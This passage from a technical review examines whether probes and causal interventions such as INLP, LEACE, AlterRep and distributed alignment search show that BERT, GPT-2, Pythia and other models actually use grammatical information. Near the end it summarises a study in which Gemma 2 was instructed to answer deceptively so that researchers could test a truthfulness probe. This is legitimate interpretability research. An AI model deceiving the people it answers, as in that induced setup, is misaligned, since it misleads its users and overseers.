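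|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.3 | 12.6 | 7.21 | 0.27 |
| Type of phrase | 86.7 | 35.7 | 7.17 | 0.23 |
| Type of named entity | 93.8 | 15.9 | 7.64 | 0.70 |
| Semantic role | 85.5 | 33.4 | 7.04 | 0.10 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 90.5 | 78.3 | 7.39 | 0.45 |

All five removals harmed the model more than the random one did, and the paper concludes that all five properties are useful for predicting words. The evidence is thin because the random removal had already ruined the model. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.42 amounts to a choice among about 31 equally likely tokens, and 6.94 to a choice among about 1,030. The differences between properties are small compared with that damage, and the paper warns that the heads may have carried other information too. Some heads may have only matched the words after the separator with the same words in the sentence.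 That would explain why accuracy on part of speech fell to 1.9%, far below what always guessing the same part of speech achieves.

The paper also reports that, as in BERT, probe accuracy does not reflect a property's importance. But its rankings of accuracy and importance have a correlation of 0.7, and the two properties with the lowest probe accuracy are also the two least important. Five properties are too few to show whether accuracy reflects importance.

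In both GPT-2 and BERT, removing information about part of speech or named entities does more harm than a random removal of the same size. The sizes of the effects aren't comparable, because one experiment removes two thirds of the attention heads throughout a network and measures loss on running text, while the other changes one hidden state just before the output and counts correct words. A larger effect in one model therefore wouldn't show that it relies more on grammar.

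### When erasure removes too much or too little

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, raise the most serious objection to INLP. A probe can use any feature that helps predict the labels, including features that are only correlated with the property. They prove that a probe can use these correlated features even when the property's own features are enough to classify every example correctly. Standard training methods favour a wide margin between the examples and the decision boundary, and using a correlated feature widens that margin if the feature agrees with the labels on the hardest examples.

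Suppose h₁ encodes number and h₂ encodes tense, and the model uses only the sign of h₂. Erasing number should mean removing the direction (1, 0), but past-tense sentences in the training data happen to have more plural subjects, so the probe learns (2, 1) instead. Projecting out this direction turns the state (1, 0.3) into (0.08, −0.16). The sign of h₂ flips and the model's output changes, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses number.

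Kumar and colleagues tested INLP, a method for removing information, on classifiers they had trained not to use the property being removed. One, built on RoBERTa, judged whether one sentence contradicts another without relying on words such as "no" and "never", so removing information about those words should not have affected it. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance after enough rounds of removal.

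Removing random directions doesn't control for the loss of correlated features, because random directions don't single those features out. Restoring the labels helps only partly, because the labels can make up for some of the other lost information they correlate with. Balancing the data helps more, and the sentence classifier still worked after the removal when the correlation was zero. But many grammatical properties are hard to balance; for example, nobody can collect sentences in which part of speech is independent of word choice.

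INLP can also remove too little, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still scored 85.0%. BERT's later layers might also use what INLP leaves behind. This weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If predictions get worse in the expected way, the model used at least some of the removed information, but if they don't, it may have relied on what remained. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes using a neural probe's gradients to remove this remaining information, but a different non-linear probe may still find some of it.

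Erasure can produce hidden states unlike any the later layers received in training. Kumar and colleagues prove that under mild conditions each round of INLP shortens the vectors, until nothing is left. Removing random directions as a control accounts for some of this effect, but hidden states may vary more along the directions that separate classes, in which case removing those directions changes the states more than removing random ones.

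Harding's two requirements, to remove all of the property and to leave everything else alone, therefore trade off against each other. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues measure the first as completeness and the second as selectivity in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026).

### LEACE

Much of INLP's damage comes from the number of directions it removes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses mean projection, which removes the difference between the average vectors of the two classes, and gets similar results on gender with one projection instead of 35 rounds. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why averages are enough. The average score that a linear probe gives to plural nouns equals the score it gives to their average hidden state. So if plural and singular nouns have the same average hidden state, every linear probe gives both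 groups the same average score. For the loss functions that researchers normally use to train probes, no linear probe can then do better than one that ignores the hidden state. The converse also holds, so linear erasure succeeds exactly when all classes have the same average hidden state.

Many transformations achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by average squared distance:

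r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

LEACE first subtracts the overall average μ from each state and applies W, which rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions. Q then picks out the part that varies with the labels, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original state. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, while INLP removed 360 and still left some information that a linear probe could read.

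Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. Their main results are for unmasked words, which BERT reproduces 94.1% of the time without erasure. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent after erasing the property, followed by the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

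| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property in two of the three cases. With the newer methods, erasing the property always lowered accuracy more, and restoring the labels raised it above 96%. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than INLP suggested. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 85 points with INLP, but by only 7 with LEACE and 15 with mean projection. The random control is also a weak test for the newer methods, because removing 41 random directions out of 768 barely affects accuracy.

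The layer where erasing a property does the most harm also depends on the erasure method. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from unmasked words in BERT, INLP did the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

LEACE's edits are small enough to apply at every layer in turn, which prevents later layers from restoring the property in linear form. Belrose and colleagues did this with part of speech in seven generative models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. In the largest Pythia, with 12 billion parameters, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 for random erasure. These results are much clearer than those for GPT-2 and are good evidence that generative models also use linearly encoded part of speech. The size of the effect is less reliable. The scrubbed Pythia did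 worse than a predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies, which would score 2.66 on the same text. Although each edit was the smallest possible, repeating the edits at every layer seems to have damaged more than the model's access to part of speech.

### What LEACE leaves unsolved

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. In the earlier example of a non-linear code, plural nouns are at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and singular nouns are at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If all four points are equally common, both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, and a later layer could still tell the classes apart. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove non-linear information in general without badly damaging the rest of the representation. LEACE also does not separate number from whatever correlates with it. If plural subjects are more common in the past tense, removing number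 also removes some information about tense.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points to gaps even within linear erasure. A linear score can still help tell two classes apart when their averages are equal. If three plural nouns score 1, 1 and −2 and three singular nouns all score 0, the averages match, but a plural outscores a singular two times out of three. Information can also survive within subgroups. Suppose plural nouns lie on one side of a boundary and plural verbs on the other, much as in BERT's lower layers. The differences may cancel out in the averages over all words, so LEACE leaves that direction unchanged, but a probe for nouns only could still read their number perfectly.

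How much this matters in practice depends on how a model stores the information it uses. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applied LEACE to syntactic relations in models that translate sentences or convert them into formal meanings. It concludes from the effects that these models encode most of the syntactic information they use linearly. The erasure was fairly selective, since it only slightly reduced accuracy in translating single content words, a task that needs no syntax.

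In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed number from a generative model much more selectively. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few dozen features from a list of thousands, and many of these features have a recognisable meaning. Removing the "plural" features from the subject in prompts such as "the men in the park" made the model produce singular verbs. Experiments on the larger Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results. Some features that marked plural nouns had no effect on the verb, so a probe might well have picked up features that the model did not use to choose the verb.

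The corresponding "singular" features had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that Pythia-70M marks plurals and treats a noun without the mark as singular. If so, erasing number doesn't have to leave a model undecided between "is" and "are". Deleting the plural mark from "keys" would make the model treat it as singular, whereas LEACE moves singular and plural nouns to a shared average, which may correspond to neither. Both edits could be called erasing number, but they could produce different verbs.

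## Testing use by changing information

Erasing number can leave a model either favoring neither singular nor plural or treating every noun as singular, so it isn't clear which verb to expect afterwards. Switching number from plural to singular, however, should make "is" more likely than "are".

A switch is also easier to tell apart from general damage. Suppose a model picks the right verb in 95% of sentences. Scrambling its hidden states could lower its accuracy to about 50%, since it chooses between two verb forms, but a complete switch of number would lower it to about 5%. Damage could still make the model always choose "is", which would look like a successful switch in plural sentences, so researchers need to switch number in both directions.

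### An interchange, step by step

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies part of a hidden state from the source run into the base run to try to change the base run's output. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses pairs such as the base "The author near the senators", which should be followed by "is", and the source "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "are".

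Copying the whole hidden state would also carry over everything else that differs between the two runs. A narrower version copies only the state's value along one direction a, a vector of length 1:

h′ = h_base + (a · h_source − a · h_base) a

The dot product a · h multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. Suppose hidden states have three numbers and a = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The table shows invented hidden states for "senators", the last word before the verb.

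| State | Hidden state | Value along a |
|---|---|---|
| Base, singular subject | (−2, −1, 3) | −2 |
| Source, plural subject | (2, 1, 4) | 2 |
| Base after the interchange | (0.4, 2.2, 3) | 2 |

The source's value along direction a is 4 higher than the base's, so the interchange adds 4a = (2.4, 3.2, 0) to the base. The new state matches the source along a and the base in every perpendicular direction. The model then runs its remaining layers on the new state and predicts a verb.

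Arora and colleagues measure the effect as a log odds-ratio, where P is the probability before the interchange and P′ the probability after it:

effect = log [ P(is) / P(are) × P′(are) / P′(is) ]

If "is" falls from 90% to 20% and "are" rises from 10% to 80%, the effect is log(9 × 4), or about 3.6. If neither changes, the effect is 0. If both move to 50%, the effect is log 9, or about 2.2, so a positive effect doesn't always mean that the model now favors "are".

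If the direction a is the weight vector of a linear probe, the interchange tests whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. Emneby and colleagues did this with birth years and found that the direction from their unregularised probe had no useful effect.

### Correcting a recurrent network

Researchers were using probes to change a model's output before BERT appeared. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM language model, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries an internal state forward. They trained linear probes to predict from this state whether the main verb should be singular or plural. Probes on one part of the state averaged 91% accuracy across the words of sentences where the model went on to get the verb right, but 65% where it got the verb wrong. In the latter sentences, the probes were already less accurate at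 the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

Giulianelli and colleagues intervened just after the subject. They compared the probe's prediction with the correct grammatical number, calculated how to change the network's state to reduce the probe's error, and changed it slightly in that direction. The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

| Test sentences | Correct verbs before | Correct verbs after |
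|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| With random words of the same grammatical types | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The first gain amounts to three more correct verbs, out of only 41 original sentences. The second is more substantial, at 18 more out of 369. In "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". The intervention reversed this and barely changed the scores of the words in between.

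The gain shows that a probe-guided change at the subject can affect a verb several words later. It doesn't show that the network could have corrected itself, because the researchers supplied the correct answer. The experiment also only pushed the network toward the correct number, and most of its errors remained. Pushing it toward the wrong number in sentences it had got right would have tested more directly whether it relies on the information.

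### Clause boundaries and parse trees in BERT

In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". A model that placed the verb inside the clause would make it agree with "officers" and choose "are". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues tested whether BERT uses clause boundaries to decide which noun a verb agrees with.

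Their method, AlterRep, starts with the erasure method INLP, which here finds eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Instead of deleting the hidden state's components along these directions, AlterRep sets their signs:

h_inside = h_rest + α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

h_outside = h_rest − α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

The w's are the directions, each of length 1, and h_rest is the part of the hidden state perpendicular to all of them. The strength α was 4. All eight classifiers classify h_inside as inside a relative clause and h_outside as outside one, whether or not the word is actually in one.

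The training sentences contained only past-tense verbs, which rarely show number in English, so the directions were unlikely to capture number. The same words also appeared both inside and outside relative clauses. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

Ravfogel and colleagues masked the verb, changed its hidden state at one layer and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". In the smaller BERT, the wrong verb had an average probability of 8% before the intervention. Encoding the verb as inside the clause raised this by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Encoding it as outside the clause lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, which was within the margin of error, but there was little room for it to fall. In sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, encoding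 the verb as outside the clause lowered the wrong verb's probability by up to 16 points.

The change had no significant effect where clause boundaries shouldn't matter, for example when both nouns were plural. Changing eight random directions had very small effects that didn't follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. BERT therefore seems to have a partly general representation of relative clauses and to use it when predicting agreement.

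Probes could detect the clause boundaries at every layer, but the predicted effects appeared only in layers 5 to 8. In the larger BERT they appeared in layers 12 to 17 of 24, and a two-layer version showed none. Even at the layer with the strongest effect in the smaller BERT, the wrong verb's average probability reached only about 22%. Either BERT has other ways to find the subject, or AlterRep changed only some of the information that BERT uses.

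Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, changed the whole parse tree that a structural probe recovers from BERT's hidden states. They used sentences that have two possible readings until a missing verb is filled in. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling", "was" means that only the dog is falling, while "were" means that the woman saw both of them falling. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the hidden states until the probe's output was as close as possible to the parse tree for one of the two readings, then had BERT fill in the verb.

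The experiments used a version of the larger BERT. Adjusting hidden states to the plural reading with a three-layer probe of tree distances significantly raised the probability of plural verbs at layers 6 to 14 and some others. Adjustments with this probe also shifted predictions as expected in "When the dog scratched the vet … ran", where the missing word is an adverb such as "immediately" under one tree and a noun or pronoun such as "she" under the other. Adjustments with a linear distance probe had weaker effects. A probe for each word's depth in the tree predicted depth well, but adjustments with it had no consistent effect on the verb.

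Tucker and colleagues also tested a BERT trained further to answer questions, such as who had the telescope in "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". Their probes recovered syntax well from this model too, but changing the tree had no consistent effect on its answers. They suggest that the model may not use the syntax their probes detect, but acknowledge that a negative result can't prove this. So whether a masked model responds to a change in syntax can depend on its task and on the probe guiding the change.

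### Partial parses in GPT-2

A generative model has to predict the next word before the sentence is complete, so any parse it uses must be partial. In "Even though the band left the party", "the party" could be the object of "left", but if the next words are "went on", it is the subject of a new clause. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, looked for these partial parses in the smallest and largest GPT-2 models.

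The probes imitate a parser that keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step, the probe predicts whether to join the top two trees or wait for the next word. If it joins them, it also predicts which of their head words depends on the other. The first design uses distances between hidden states, as a structural probe does. The second feeds the hidden states of the two head words into a small neural network. The third has no explicit stack and can use every earlier word.

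Eisape and colleagues then adjusted GPT-2's hidden states in small steps to make one partial parse more probable according to the probe, and measured the probability of continuations that fit each parse. Only interventions using the small neural network with the stack changed these probabilities as predicted. The design without a stack predicted the parser's individual steps best, but interventions using it didn't have the expected effect on the next words. As with birth years in Llama, the probe that predicted most accurately wasn't the one that best identified what the model uses.

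The largest effect was at layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where continuations such as "went on" became about eight times as likely. The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, which would be about twentyfold. An eightfold increase is 3 bits, so the unit is probably a mistake. Eisape and colleagues describe their effects as small in absolute terms, which is compatible with a large ratio, since a continuation that rises from 0.1% to 0.8% becomes eight times as likely but remains improbable. The intervention also had less predictable effects on continuations that fitted both parses or neither, so it may have changed more than the parse.

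### Learning a direction from its effect

Whereas a probe learns which direction predicts a label, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction changes the output when a researcher interchanges the values along it. It starts with a random direction a and carries out interchanges on many pairs of sentences. After each batch, it adjusts a to reduce

− Σ log P_a(word that fits the source)

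where P_a is the probability after an interchange along a. The model's own parameters stay frozen. With "author" as the base and "authors" as the source, training rewards any direction that makes "are" more likely.

Arora and colleagues used 29 tasks, nearly all of them grammatical, to compare DAS with other ways of finding a direction in nine Pythia models. For each task, layer and position in the sentence, they gave every method 400 training examples and measured its effect on 100 others. To compute a method's overall score, they took its strongest effect at any position in each layer and averaged these values over layers and tasks.

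They also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. In these, the interchange must make the model predict "dog" or "give" instead of the grammatical words. A method that succeeds at this can impose arbitrary outputs, so selectivity here is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control. If the interchange shifts the odds between "dog" and "give" the wrong way, the control effect is negative and the method's selectivity is higher than its effect on the real task.

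| Pythia parameters | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Effect, difference of means | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe | Selectivity, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

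The difference of means is the average hidden state of one class minus that of the other. In the largest model, an effect of 3.42 multiplies the odds in favour of the source's word by about 31, assuming natural logarithms. The DAS effect multiplies them by about 21,000. A random direction had an effect of 0.01, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. Linear probes therefore find directions that influence grammatical predictions, at least on average and at the best positions.

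DAS has by far the largest effects, but the probes are more selective in models with at least 160 million parameters. Arora and colleagues infer that much of the advantage of DAS comes from its access to the model's output during training. DAS even had an effect in a Pythia model with its initial random weights, which had not learned any grammar.

Both methods largely agreed on where in the sentence the information mattered. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "no" allows the sentence to continue with "any". In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, this information moved from "no" to "that" in the early layers, then to "has" and finally to "landed", where the model used it to predict "any". Early in training, the information moved directly to the end of the sentence, and the intermediate steps through "that" and "has" appeared later.

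### Agreement in English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced subject-verb agreement through Gemma 2B, a generative model from Google. They ran the model on a sentence and replaced the output of one component with its output from a run where the subject had the opposite number. At the last word before the verb, one attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect of any head.

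They then found the direction along which this head's output varied most, without using labels for grammatical number. This direction clearly separated singular from plural subjects. They also found a unit in the same layer that reads the head's output. Positive activation of this unit promotes "are" and "were", while negative activation promotes "is" and "was".

In the causal test, the direction found in English was applied to Spanish sentences. A multiple of it was added to the head's output when the subject was singular and subtracted when the subject was plural. On average, this reversed the model's preference between the verb forms in both cases. In one example, the ten most likely next tokens included the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue" before the intervention. Afterward, they included the plural forms "son" and "eran" instead, along with common words such as "de", "en" and "y"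 that had been there before.

This is good evidence that Gemma uses a representation of number that English and Spanish share. A direction specific to English verb forms would probably not work on Spanish ones. General damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation, because the change worked both ways.

In the later Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the average preference for plural subjects but only weakened it for singular ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used separate examples to choose the size of the push, so the result does not show that ordinary variation along the direction would change the verb. They tested only Gemma models.

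### Paths the model does not normally take

An interchange can change the output as predicted and still mislead researchers about how the model works. Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. A small invented network shows how it can arise.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first, h₁, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, but no later layer reads it. The second, h₂, is 0 in every ordinary sentence, although later layers would respond if it changed. The network really gets the subject's number from another word. When the subject is singular, the output is

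P(plural verb) = σ(−2 + 4h₂)

where σ again turns a number into a probability. The table shows what happens when the base is singular and the source is plural.

| Intervention | Resulting hidden state | Probability of a plural verb |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 12% |
| Copy the whole hidden state from the source | (1, 0) | 12% |
| Interchange along h₁, the probe's direction | (1, 0) | 12% |
| Interchange along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 88% |

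The source and the base differ along the diagonal only because h₁ differs. But moving the base along the diagonal also changes h₂, which never varies in ordinary text and has a strong effect on the output. DAS could learn the diagonal because it searches for any direction that produces the right verb. A researcher might then conclude that the network uses grammatical number at this point, even though it relies on another word.

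Copying the whole hidden state reveals the problem: if the complete state from the plural sentence has no effect but one component of it does, the component is probably not doing what it does in normal processing. This problem is less likely to affect Ferrando and Costa-jussà's result, because they had already copied complete outputs of the attention head between sentences and found that these affected the verb. For CausalGym, the effects of DAS in an untrained model and on arbitrary words show that a large effect doesn't require a grammatical mechanism, but they don't show how often DAS relies on a path like the one in this example.

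### Incomplete changes and side effects

Even a change along the right path may leave some of the property intact or disturb something else. Canby and colleagues proposed ways to measure both problems in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), and Khorasani and colleagues applied them to agreement in sentences from Wikipedia. Suppose a researcher changes the encoded number of "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet" from plural to singular. The researcher can then use one set of probes to check whether the hidden state now encodes a singular subject, and another to check whether the information about "cabinet" is unchanged.

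Completeness is 1 if the probe for the changed property gives the intended value with certainty. Selectivity, in this different sense, is 1 if the other probe's predictions don't change at all. Reliability combines them:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

A low score on either measure pulls the reliability down. The table gives the results for AlterRep on two generative models.

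| Model | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

AlterRep almost completely changed the information about the subject's number in both models, as measured by the probe. In Pythia, it also greatly altered the information about the other noun. If the verb then changes, the researcher can't be sure which of the two alterations caused it.

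Khorasani and colleagues propose a method that makes the change without a probe. It adjusts the hidden state to raise the score of the desired verb and lower that of the original one, and its reliability was 0.87 on Llama and 0.89 on Pythia. This may be useful for controlling a model, but it is a poor test of whether the model uses grammatical number. At the last layer, where they usually intervene, the method adds the model's output vector for "are" and subtracts the one for "is". That would favour "are" even in a model that had learned nothing about number.

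As with erasure, later layers may still be able to use an old value that the checking probe doesn't detect. High selectivity is evidence only about the properties the researcher checked.

### When only part of a probe's direction matters

A model may also use only some of the information a probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, posted in September 2026, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues examined this with a probe for truthfulness rather than grammar. They instructed a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as true or false. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's hidden states into 16,384 features.

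They ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's preference between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists, though about two would be expected by chance. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only on the probe's list changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%.

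The probe-only features affected the probe's output more than the shared features did. A probe's direction can therefore combine features that the model uses with features that mainly affect the probe. Even if an interchange along the whole direction changes the model's output, some parts of the direction may not have contributed.

The gap between 27% and 6% is partly due to how the researchers chose the features, because they picked the shared ones for their estimated influence on the answer. When they ranked features on half of the data and removed them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only ones and 1.0% for random ones. The order stayed the same, but the gap between shared and probe-only features was much smaller. The shared features also did not simply make the model more truthful, since 86 of the 90 answers that changed in one test went from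 "True" to "False". These results do not show whether probes for grammatical number mix used and unused features in similar proportions.

### Comparing interventions on masked and generative models

Interventions are still uncommon in research on syntax. Only 19% of the studies reviewed by Graichen and colleagues intervene on a model. None of the experiments described here applies the same intervention to a matched pair of masked and generative models. The 14-point rise in BERT's probability of error and the eightfold increase in the probability of a continuation in GPT-2 can't be used to compare the two models, because the results involve different properties, methods and measures.

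In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (August 2026), Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues applied one procedure to four generative models and three masked ones. But the models also differ in training data, tokens and training recipe, so Bernas and colleagues treat the differences between them as descriptive.

Bernas and colleagues split hidden states into components, weighted each component between 0 and 1, and replaced the original state with the weighted combination. They looked for the smallest total weight that would preserve the model's predictions. They did not test whether switching a grammatical property produces the corresponding change in the output.

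They found that a typical model needed only 6.6% of the total possible weight to keep its predictions nearly the same. Accuracy on the target token fell by 0.8 percentage points, even though the new states reproduced the original ones barely better than a constant average would. When they instead chose the weights to reproduce the hidden states, the models kept 73%. Much of the variation in a hidden state therefore seems to matter little for the prediction being tested, though it may matter for predictions at other positions.

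A direct comparison could use the paired Ettin models. In the generative model, the researcher would swap the information about grammatical number at "senators" in "The author near the senators", where the model predicts the verb. In the masked model, the researcher would swap it at the masked verb, using a sentence with no later words that reveal the verb's number. The researcher would need to repeat the swap at every layer, because the two models may move this information to these positions at different depths.
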